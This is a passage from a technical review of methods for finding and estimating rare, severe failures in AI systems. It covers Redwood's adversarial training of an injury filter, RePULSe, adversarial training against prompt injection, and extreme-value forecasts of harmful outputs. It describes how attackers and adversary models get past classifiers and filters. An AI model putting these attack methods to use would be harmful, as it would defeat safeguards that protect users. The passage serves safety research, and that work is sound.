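where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, $\nu_0$ is a reference distribution that includes the tail, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The examples determine the predictions where there are data. The penalty then forces the model to produce some extreme outcomes, and the cheapest place to put them is where no example contradicts them.

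In a test with two inputs, Chang and Sapsis trained networks on 100 points chosen to avoid one high peak. An ordinary network missed the peak. With the penalty, the network produced high values in the tail, and its distribution of outcomes came much closer to the true one, but the peak was often in the wrong place. Over 20 training runs, its position had a standard deviation of about 4.0, while the true peak was only 2.9 from the origin. Many different surrogates fit the distribution equally well because it shows how often extremes occur but not which inputs cause them.

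The same thing happened with real rainfall. Using 25 years of data for the United States, Chang and Sapsis trained networks to turn coarse rainfall maps into detailed ones, and controlled the distribution of the heaviest rainfall anywhere on the map. In two of their examples, the ordinary network missed an extreme downpour, while the network with the penalty produced one of a realistic size but put it somewhat in the wrong place. In a third, the network with the penalty produced a downpour that never happened. They describe such results as plausible candidates for extreme events. These could help test whether a drainage system would cope, but not decide which town to evacuate.

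In most of these tests the reference distribution was the true one, which nobody has in practice. Chang and Sapsis suggest that a reference distribution could come from physical theory, a larger set of unlabelled data or an assumed family of extreme-value distributions, but they leave obtaining a trustworthy one to future work. The penalty pulls the model towards the reference distribution's tail. If an engineer supplies a distribution whose tail is too thin, the model will learn to underestimate the worst storms, and data without extremes cannot correct this.

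## Searching for failures and training on them: an injury filter and a language model's worst outputs

No selection method can pick a failure that its pool doesn't contain, so the alternative is to search for failures. People or a second model construct inputs that make the system fail, or deliberately sample its worst outputs, and developers train the system on what they find. These searches can find failures hundreds or thousands of times faster than random testing, but it is much less clear that training on those failures removes the ones nobody found. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in 2022 on a filter that detects injuries in text. Afterwards, people needed twice as long to find a new failure, but the filter missed just as many injuries in ordinary text as before.

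### Catastrophes that never happened

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano formalised the case for searching for failures as a problem called learning with catastrophes. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. A judge, such as a human reviewer, can say whether a transcript is catastrophic. Christiano evaluates a learning algorithm by the probability that it causes a catastrophe and the total reward it collects if it doesn't.

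The judge can also assess transcripts of events that never happened. For example, a carmaker can invent a scene in which a child runs out between two parked buses, test the driving software in it and have the judge assess the response. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. If only outcomes counted, no agent could be safe, because some imaginable environments end in disaster whatever the agent does.

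Before each real episode, the idealised algorithm runs the agent in every possible environment. If any run ends in catastrophe, that transcript is added to the training data with a reward of −1, and the search starts again. With a competent learner, the search ends after a limited number of catastrophes, roughly as many as the agent needs to learn a safe policy. The search takes exponential time, so the practical version replaces it with an adversary, a second agent that acts as the environment and earns +1 for every catastrophe it causes. The agent goes on to a real episode once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. The hope is that catastrophes are more likely with the adversary than in real episodes.

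Severity enters this model through the judge, as a threshold. Everything above the line counts the same.

### Learning from clumsier agents

An adversary needs failures to learn from, but a robust agent rarely fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this by learning from earlier versions of the same agent. They spent 300,000 episodes training a simulated humanoid to stand, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. It had fallen far more often earlier in training, so they used those falls to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting position. The search draws many starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeats this until the agent falls.

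In the median case, random testing needed 3,100 times as many episodes as the search to make the humanoid fall, and 198 times as many to make a simulated car hit a wall.

This is still selection from a pool, though the researchers can refill it whenever they want. The criterion is also similar to uncertainty sampling. If no starting position fails more than half the time, an accurate predictor gives the same ranking by failure probability as by entropy. The gain comes mostly from the predictor, since a model trained only on the finished agent would have had only two or three falls in its training data and would have predicted almost no risk anywhere.

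Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient if the finished agent fails in ways that its predecessors did not. A car that has learned to drive fast, for instance, can crash at speeds that earlier versions never reached.

### Redwood's injury filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested the adversarial approach on text in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, which reports a project that Christiano had proposed. A language model continued three sentences of a story with a fourth. A classifier scored that sentence for injury, and the system discarded it if the score was too high. A failure was a sentence involving injury that the system kept. Any injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted, so a cut finger and a beheading were equal failures.

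The baseline classifier was a small language model with 304 million parameters, trained on 166,210 labelled passages. It then went through three rounds of attack. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors rewrote other passages with an editing tool that showed which changes would lower the classifier's score. After each round, the classifier was retrained with the new passages replacing an equal number of ordinary ones.

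Human labels were essential because an attack that gets past the classifier may not describe an injury. Labellers found an injury in only 46% of the handwritten training passages and 21% of the paraphrases.

The researchers rejected any sentence with a score above about 0.2%, a very strict threshold. This threw out about a quarter of harmless passages, but readers liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. The table shows the average number of minutes contractors needed to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

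| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without it | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

The final classifier also resisted attacks aimed at earlier versions. Attacks that fooled it worked nearly as well on those versions, so most of its weaknesses were ones that training had not removed.

On ordinary text, however, adversarial training made no clear difference. Contractors labelled 100,033 passages not selected for injury and found 2,447 injurious. The baseline and final classifiers each missed two of these. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that 3.0 in 100,000 filtered sentences contained an injury before adversarial training and 2.2 afterwards, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely.

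Two misses are too few to detect even a halving of the failure rate. But the researchers also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where each one misses more, and saw no meaningful difference. On this evidence, training on about 19,000 attack passages did little to reduce the rare failures in ordinary stories. The attacks came from a very different distribution, and the classifier may have learned to flag heavily edited prose without getting better at recognizing injuries.

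The search worked well for finding failures. Injuries occurred in 3.0 of every 100,000 filtered sentences, so a reader would have to check about 33,000 to find one, which would take more than 90 hours at ten seconds each. A contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes to construct one.

### Mild failures and one severe one

The task didn't steer contractors towards the worst injuries, and most of the injuries they found were indirect. One researcher rated ten passages per classifier for how severe and how clear the injury was, without knowing which classifier each passage had fooled. The ratings fell somewhat with adversarial training. The worst passage in the baseline's sample described a character who had lost a hand, while the worst in the final classifier's sample only implied that someone's father had already died.

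Some severe failures remained after training. One of the researchers, using the same tool for about an hour, found a passage in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. Ziegler and colleagues attribute such finds partly to the different tactics that researchers used. A search that accepts any failure will mostly collect the easiest ones to find, as will a selection criterion that leaves out severity.

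### Drawing a language model's worst answers

The injury filter's contractors searched for inputs. When an ordinary prompt produces a terrible answer only rarely, the prompt is already known and the search is for the answer. According to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), harmful answers to some prompts appear only after 10,000 or more samples.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, designed a training method for this case, called RePULSe. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model fewer and fewer direct corrections as its bad answers become rarer. RePULSe therefore trains a second language model, the proposal $q$, to produce the answers that the main model $p$ should avoid. For each prompt, $q$ learns to imitate the distribution

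$$\sigma(s) \;\propto\; p(s)\,e^{-\beta r(s)},$$

where $r(s)$ is the reward model's score for answer $s$ and $\beta$ controls how strongly low scores count.

Suppose a model's answer to a prompt is terrible one time in 10,000, with a reward of −5, and otherwise acceptable, with a reward of 5. With $\beta=1$, the terrible answer has a 69% probability under $\sigma$. Eight samples from $p$ have a 0.08% chance of including it, while eight from $\sigma$ have a 99.99% chance.

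This is close to sampling by expected harm. If we treat $e^{-\beta r}$ as the severity of an answer, then $\sigma$ draws each answer in proportion to its probability times its severity. An answer with a reward of −7 would come up 7.4 times as often as an equally likely answer with a reward of −5.

The proposal only approximates $\sigma$, so RePULSe reweights its samples, as in importance sampling. The main model's parameters then move in the direction

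$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\big[(r(s)-b)\,\nabla\log p(s)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\log p(s)\big].$$

The left-hand term is ordinary reinforcement learning, where $b$ is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. The right-hand term makes the bad answers less likely. Values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best. Higher values damaged average performance, and lower ones had too little effect on bad answers.

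Zhao and colleagues show that the right-hand term is equivalent, on average, to subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward of bad answers. A developer could therefore pursue the same goal without a proposal. In practice, though, the proposal matters, because a penalty on an answer that is never sampled has no effect.

### Results and the cost to average reward

Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with two standard algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. They also tested a version of REINFORCE with an extra penalty for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that drew its bad answers from the main model. Because RePULSe has to sample from two models, they gave every method the same total number of samples, which meant RePULSe updated the main model half as often as the others.

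The smallest experiment used one prompt and answers of at most two tokens (words or parts of words), so the exact probability of a swear word could be calculated. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first, then barely reduced it further. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward as the other methods.

The larger experiments used 20,000 prompts, some of them harmful, and two small chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. An answer counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for the smaller model, on a scale from about −7 to 7, or below −7 for the larger one, on a scale from about −10 to 10. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the share of bad answers with the larger model, but with the smaller model it did so only where bad answers were already rare. It also appeared to make the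 models harder to attack with automatically generated text added to the prompt, but that test covered only ten prompts.

Average performance in these experiments included a penalty for drifting from the original model, and such a penalty makes some cost unavoidable. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $p_0$ the original model, the best achievable model is

$$p^{*}(s) \;\propto\; p_0(s)\,e^{\,r(s)/\lambda}.$$

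It gives some probability to every answer that the original model could produce. With $\lambda=2$, the value used for the larger chat model, an answer that started at 1% and scores ten points below all the others ends up at about one in 15,000. Any model that produces that answer less often must have a lower average return. RePULSe can make rare failures rarer with a smaller loss in average performance, but developers still have to decide how large a loss to accept.

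The results depended on training close to convergence. With weaker drift penalties, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe did worse than standard methods that had made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also expect the search to get harder when the original model is already good, because the proposal then has few bad answers to learn from. The evidence is therefore weakest for the models with the rarest failures. The paper is motivated by one-in-a-million failures, but its test of the larger model drew only 10,000 answers from each trained copy.

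Answers with low reward also aren't always harmful. The proposal learned to give harmful answers to harmful requests, but on harmless ones it tended to produce nonsense. When asked about the benefits of drinking water, the larger proposal produced a list of metals. The formula for $\sigma$ applies to each prompt separately, so a prompt whose worst answer is gibberish gets the same total weight $\alpha$ as one whose worst answer is lethal. The method therefore accounts for severity only when choosing among answers to the same prompt.

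### How this differs from selecting for information

An information score favours examples whose labels would teach the model something, while RePULSe favours bad answers that the language model might give, so the two can give the same answer opposite priorities. Suppose the reward model is already certain, and right, that one of the language model's possible answers to a prompt is far worse than the rest. A human label on that answer would teach the reward model nothing, but RePULSe samples the answer often to make the language model less likely to give it.

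Search doesn't check whether a region that looks safe really is, and it can put a lot of effort into inputs that would never occur. A passage that took an hour of deliberate rewriting may add almost nothing to expected harm, because real inputs hardly ever look like it. Whether such a failure matters depends on who uses the system, since a storyteller will probably never meet it by accident but an attacker can repeat it as often as they like. RePULSe avoids part of this problem because $\sigma$ includes the factor $p(s)$, which favors likely bad answers over far-fetched ones.

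### Searches that keep finding the same thing

An adversary that earns the same reward for every success gets no extra reward for varying its attacks. Redwood's team tried to replace its contractors with a language model and found that the model's passages had little variety. The team had no automatic way to tell whether a passage described an injury, so it rewarded the model for passages on which two classifiers disagreed. Often they disagreed only because one had flagged a harmless passage.

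*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that a model reads during a task. The training attacks came from a learned adversary that had settled on a few patterns. Attacks from a different kind of search then succeeded against the trained model in 40% of attempts.

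Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising the proposal heavily for missing any kind of bad answer that is common under $\sigma$. Even so, one of the training rules they tested could get stuck, because if all the proposal's samples for a prompt were identical, it made that answer still more likely. The rule they adopted makes no change in that situation, which avoids reinforcing the repeated answer but gives the proposal no information about where to find others.

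Continuing to search for failures during training helps. *DARWIN* (2026) compared a safety filter trained against an evolving adversary with one trained on a fixed set of attacks from the adversary's final version, using the same budget. Across nine benchmarks, the first filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content and the second caught 89.6%. In *RvB* (2026), which also alternated between attack and defence, filters from later rounds did better against the attacks from every round, including the oldest. This is evidence that new fixes don't just undo earlier ones.

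Neither result shows that the search was complete. The final filter in *RvB* still let through more than half of the newest attacks, and *DARWIN* reports that new and unseen attacks kept exposing weaknesses. A filter can improve against every attack its adversary has produced and still be vulnerable to attacks the adversary never tried.

### When nobody can afford to try

Searching for failures also requires a setting where they do no harm. A bad sentence in a test does no damage, but a surgical robot can't learn its limits by exceeding them on patients, and a simulator may not reproduce the failures that occur in real operations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a human mentor what to do. The agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Even if that chance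 is 99.99% per step, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without a catastrophe.

They prove that in general an agent either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, their algorithm becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero.

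A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), summarises the rule as acting independently when the situation is close to one the agent has already asked about, and asking for help otherwise. This is a form of active learning, though Plaut and colleagues knew of no earlier results in that field that account for irreversible harm. Because the rule depends on familiarity, the agent still asks about a new kind of situation when it is confident but wrong.

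The guarantee assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ is the mentor's choice there, then for some constant $L$

$$\big|\mu(x,m(x))-\mu(x,m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Suppose the features place a request to poison rats only 0.001 away from a request to poison a colleague, and the same advice has no chance of causing a catastrophe in the first case but is certain to cause one in the second. Then $L$ has to be at least 1,000. Since the chances lie between 0 and 1, the inequality no longer limits how much they can differ between situations more than 0.001 apart.

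## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

A search can show that a failure is possible, but weighting examples by expected harm also requires an estimate of how often the failure will happen. If a failure never appeared in testing, its observed rate is zero, so its expected harm is also zero, and a harm-weighted rule would rank a lethal answer below a typo that did appear. Researchers can estimate such rates from near misses, or by making failures more frequent and correcting for it afterwards. On test problems the estimates are often right to within a factor of ten, but they can be far too low when the sample lacks the kind of input that fails. They also cover only harms that somebody has defined in advance.

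### The price of direct sampling

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million independent attempts. The table shows how many attempts direct sampling needs.

| Goal | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| A 50% chance of seeing at least one failure | 693,000 |
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure | 3.0 million |
| An estimated rate with a standard error of 10% | 100 million |

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

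Direct sampling gives almost no information about rarer failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that sampling can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$, because the observed rate is almost always zero in both cases.

Small samples can also make models look equally safe when they aren't. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When the models gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word each time, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

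### Extending a line from the highest scores

A 15-metre wave tells engineers something about 20-metre waves, but a harmless reply says little about how close the model came to a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get round this by scoring each query by its elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. This number is informative even if no sampled reply was harmful. They then put it on a different scale:

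$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

On this scale, extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then in the upper tail

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b .$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to the size of the deployment. For example, suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth-highest probability is $10^{-6}$ and the highest is $10^{-4}$, with the others on the line between them. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, as the queries become ten times rarer. On the same line, it shrinks by that factor with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to 2.67 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.78 for the worst of 100,000. The forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore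 about 0.017, or one in 60.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several Claude models. In most of these tests, $p$ was the probability of one particular harmful answer, which can be computed without sampling. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest $p$ among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

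Small probabilities add up over many queries, so Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment. Their forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The largest deployments tested were about a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, so a forecast from a thousand queries to a billion goes well beyond the evidence. Both sets also came from the same source, but real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt.

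### A kind of input that the sample lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on real user prompts. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts used only 44 prompts. For all eleven open-weight models, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models.

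To explain such errors, Schwarzer and Niekum split the difference between the forecast and the highest deployment score into three main parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{highest score} \approx T + C - G .$$

The first part, $T$, is random error that depends on which prompts happen to be in the sample. When the line is fitted to ten scores, this error makes the forecast slightly too high on average. The curvature term $C$ is negative if high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies and positive if they do so faster. The occupancy term $G$ is positive when the deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that the sample lacks, and zero otherwise.

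The numerical example above shows how large $G$ can be. Suppose one query in 20,000 belongs to an unusual kind on which the model fails 90% of the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 5% chance of including one, so the forecast for 100,000 queries will usually still be 0.017. The deployment will contain about five such queries, and the true worst case will be more than 50 times the forecast. The forecast can be this wrong even when the ten highest scores lie perfectly on a line, because those scores all come from ordinary queries.

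The forecasts on toxic prompts could be too low because the sample lacked a kind of prompt or because the tail curves away from the line. The direction of the error also depends on the sample size. With a similar offensive-word score for Qwen3-0.6B, one of the eleven models, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts but too high from 5,000 or 25,000. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the scores approach a ceiling while the line continues past it. Because the error can go either way, adding a fixed safety margin would not reliably correct the forecast.

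### Training a model to fit the forecast

If ordinary inputs carry little information about the rare ones, no method can predict the worst case from them alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of tasks into a small sample and a large mock deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the sample, and train the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

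The model could make the forecast accurate by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on new tasks rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method prevents this by ignoring any part of the update that would raise a task's risk score.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method in two constructed settings where the sample usually contains no dangerous tasks. In the first, a small language model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are much stronger attacks than the rest. A sample of 44 prompts usually contains none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. In the second, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts are full of traps. The table compares the method with training that simply minimises the risk on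 the same tasks.

| | Training for the forecast | Minimising risk directly |
|---|---|---|
| Password: reduction in squared forecast error | About 60-fold | Less than 6-fold |
| Password: fall in the highest leak probability | About 40 orders of magnitude | About 40 orders of magnitude |
| Grid: reduction in squared forecast error | 14-fold | 15-fold |
| Grid: reduction in the worst shortfall in return | 3.5-fold | 2.6-fold |

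These are squared errors, so a 60-fold reduction makes the typical error about eight times smaller. In the grid, direct training improved the forecast just as much as the new method did, but the new method improved it more (52-fold against 26-fold) when both forecasts also had a correction learned from the training tasks.

The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could lower it by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies from larger models in a harder version of the game. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and neither of the trained models leaked it in any.

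Real prompts were more difficult. In the first training runs on toxic prompts, the models mostly produced asterisks instead of usable replies. A version of the training that keeps the scores close to their original values cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and left ordinary replies almost intact.

The method also needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of training tasks. The new tasks in these tests were of the same kinds as the training tasks. When a small evaluation sample lacks a rare kind of input, the method can help only if the training pool contains that kind.

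### Drawing harmful answers more often

Importance sampling is a more direct way to measure a rare failure. *Estimating Tail Risks* applies it to one prompt at a time, using samples from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. An automated judge marks each answer as harmful or not. Reweighting the answers, as in RePULSe, then gives an estimate of how often the original model would answer harmfully.

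On tests of harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, the estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would usually contain no failures.

The reference estimates came from 10,000 direct samples per prompt, and the main comparison excluded prompts whose samples contained no failures. A one-in-a-million failure would be absent from 10,000 samples 99% of the time, so the tests provide little evidence about accuracy at that level.

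The method requires access to the model's weights, and the modified copy must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. The judge must also be very accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, the estimate will be about a hundred times too high, and taking more samples won't correct it.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for a slightly different one. When the researchers had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. A selection rule that classified a request as safe based on one wording could therefore be badly wrong.

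The paper also used estimates from 30% of these 7,725 rewordings to accurately predict the worst case among the rest. But the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, which makes this much easier than predicting the risk of a new kind of request.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, find unusual outputs by repeatedly revising a completed text. Their method cuts the text partway through, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that favours texts with the rare property. They demonstrated it on a small model that writes children's stories, looking for stories that are unusually hard to read, so its value for measuring harm is still untested.

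### Moving samples between unfinished answers

Weighted-ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physics, uses the original, unmodified model. The model generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, the method sorts the unfinished answers into groups and gives every group about the same number of continuations.

Suppose the method is following 100 unfinished answers, each representing 1% of the model's output, and two look suspicious. It copies the suspicious answers until there are 50 and thins the other 98 to 50. Each suspicious copy now represents 0.04% of the output, and each ordinary answer represents 1.96%. If one suspicious copy ends in a failure, it adds 0.04 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

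Liu and colleagues show that the estimate is right on average no matter how the method forms the groups. But the grouping affects how much the estimates vary, and the beginning of a text may look harmless even if it often leads to a harmful ending. They therefore group by the model's internal activations at first and switch to a harm score once there is enough text to judge.

In one test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic continuation about 1.24 times in 100,000. The table shows the results over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, with rates per 100,000. The row for direct sampling is calculated from these numbers.

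| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that estimated zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Importance sampling | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then harm score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91% |

The third row shows the best of several versions of the method. It needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. *Estimating Tail Risks* reports a much larger saving, 10- to 20-fold, on other tasks. With a poor grouping, the method was worse than direct sampling. The reference rate is uncertain by more than a quarter because it is based on about 13 failures in a million samples, so the averages don't show which method is more accurate.

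The difference in the last column is clearer and matters more for selection. Most direct runs would miss the failure and estimate its expected harm as zero. The best weighted-ensemble version nearly always detected it, though a single run could put the rate several times too high or too low.

Weighted-ensemble sampling is also more accurate than importance sampling when the definition of harm changes after the samples are collected. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and re-estimated the rate from the old samples. The true rate under the wider definition was about 29 in 100,000. The weighted-ensemble versions that switched from activations to the harm score gave estimates of 28.5 to 29.5, while importance sampling gave 12.1 because its modified model concentrated on answers that met the old definition.

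### When the rare event is the input

Measuring the failure rate on a given prompt does not show how often such prompts arrive. Wu and Hilton studied failures that depend only on the input, using small language models that always choose the most likely next token. They fed the models random text and estimated how often the models would output a particular token. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

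Importance sampling over inputs did best, but it has to find an input that triggers the event, so it is at least as hard as searching for failures. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, which can work without finding any failures. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a 2024 essay from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked, explains why. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is independently active 1% of the time. The probability is then $10^{-40}$, too small for any sample to reveal. In practice, features may not be independent, and the center's methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

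*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same test and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest events as exactly zero. The paper's alternative also works on activations, but it divides the problem into stages. If one activation in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and so on, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event, and each stage only involves estimating a probability of one in ten. The method still assumes a distribution of activations, and on some inputs that distribution fit the tail poorly, which made the estimates much too low.

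Which method did best depended on the cost of each kind of mistake. One of the scores that Parulekar and Liu used, the Itakura-Saito loss, is

$$\frac{q}{\hat q}-\log\frac{q}{\hat q}-1 ,$$

where $q$ is the true probability and $\hat q$ the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, one ten times too high costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero costs infinitely much. Under this score, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method came out ahead of the staged one because it tends to overestimate. When mistakes in both directions cost about the same, the staged method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third.

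When choosing examples, overestimating how often a failure occurs wastes some labels on a failure that hardly ever happens, but underestimating it can leave a severe failure unexamined. The worse the failure would be, the stronger the case for an estimator that tends to overestimate.

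## Putting severity into the selection rule

Developers who can estimate how often a failure happens can multiply that estimate by the failure's severity and rank candidates by expected harm. But a label is useful only if it changes what somebody does, and expected harm doesn't measure that. Researchers have tried choosing labels that reduce the actual losses from decisions, reducing the worst uncertainties, sampling training examples from the tail, and selecting examples that improve results on a list of severe cases. When somebody has stated the harm, these methods can prioritize labels for failures that would be missed by selecting on information scores. They can still miss a failure that nobody has imagined and to which the model assigns almost no probability, which is a reason to choose part of every batch at random.

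### What a label is worth to an overseer

As before, case A fails with probability 0.5 and does 1 unit of harm when it fails, while case B fails with probability 0.001 and does 10,000. Suppose an overseer can allow or block each case. The loss is the severity $s$ for allowing a failure, 1 for blocking a harmless case, and 0 for the other two combinations.

Without a label, allowing costs $ps$ on average and blocking costs $1-p$, so a sensible overseer takes the cheaper option. If a label reveals the outcome beforehand, the overseer makes no mistakes and the cost is zero. The label is therefore worth

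$$V = \min\big(ps,\; 1-p\big).$$

For A, both options have an expected loss of 0.5, so the label is worth 0.5. For B, the expected loss is 10 for allowing and 0.999 for blocking, so the label is worth 0.999.

Multiplying entropy by severity overstates the value of labeling B relative to A. It gives 0.69 for A and 79 for B, a ratio of 114, when labeling B is only twice as valuable. The multiplication treats all 10,000 units of harm as if they depended on the label, but an overseer without a label would block B and lose at most 1.

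The answer changes when wrongly blocking a case does a lot of harm. If that harm is $c$, the label is worth $\min(ps,\,(1-p)c)$. For B, this value rises with $c$ until $c$ reaches about 10, then stays at 10, the full expected harm. Wrongly refusing an ambulance call might do that much harm, and a system whose output nobody can stop is in the same position. Multiplying the probability by the severity then gives the right value, and B is worth 20 times as much as A. Multiplying the entropy by the severity still overstates B's value nearly eightfold.

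### Choosing the label that most reduces the real loss

The overseer's calculation is a special case of a general rule. Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026), in *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, start from the loss $\ell(z,a)$ of taking action $a$ when the truth is $z$. The uncertainty that matters is the expected loss of the best available action:

$$h[p] = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\big[\ell(z,a)\big].$$

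A candidate's score is the average amount by which its label would lower $h$. If the action is to state a probability and the loss is logarithmic, $h$ is the entropy and the score is the expected information gain. Selecting for information is therefore the right policy for someone whose real loss is logarithmic and weights every outcome equally.

The minimum is easy to find with two actions. When the action is a predicted number or a list of probabilities, the method would have to search for the best action again for every candidate and every possible label. Huang and colleagues show that a large family of losses avoids this search, including squared error and logarithmic loss with any weight $w(z)$ on the outcome. For weighted squared error,

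$$\ell(z,a) = w(z)\,(z-a)^2, \qquad h[p] = \bar w\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_w}(z), \qquad p_w(z) = \frac{w(z)\,p(z)}{\bar w},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight. The formula tilts the distribution towards the outcomes that matter and then measures the spread of the tilted version.

The logarithmic version works the same way, with entropy in place of variance. In case B, a weight of 10,000 on failure raises its probability from 0.1% to 91% after tilting, and $h$ is 3.35. The table compares the possible scores.

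| Score | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.0079 |
| Value of a label, blocking costs 1 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Weighted logarithmic loss | 0.69 | 3.35 |
| Expected harm (value of a label if nobody can block) | 0.5 | 10 |
| Entropy times severity | 0.69 | 79 |

B ranks first on every score that includes severity, but its lead varies widely from score to score. The size of the lead depends on what people can do with the answer.

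Huang and colleagues tested the weighted squared error on an artificial curve with several peaks, where errors mattered exponentially more at high values. Each run started with three labelled points and added 25. The table shows average test losses over 25 runs.

| How the points were chosen | Plain squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce plain squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
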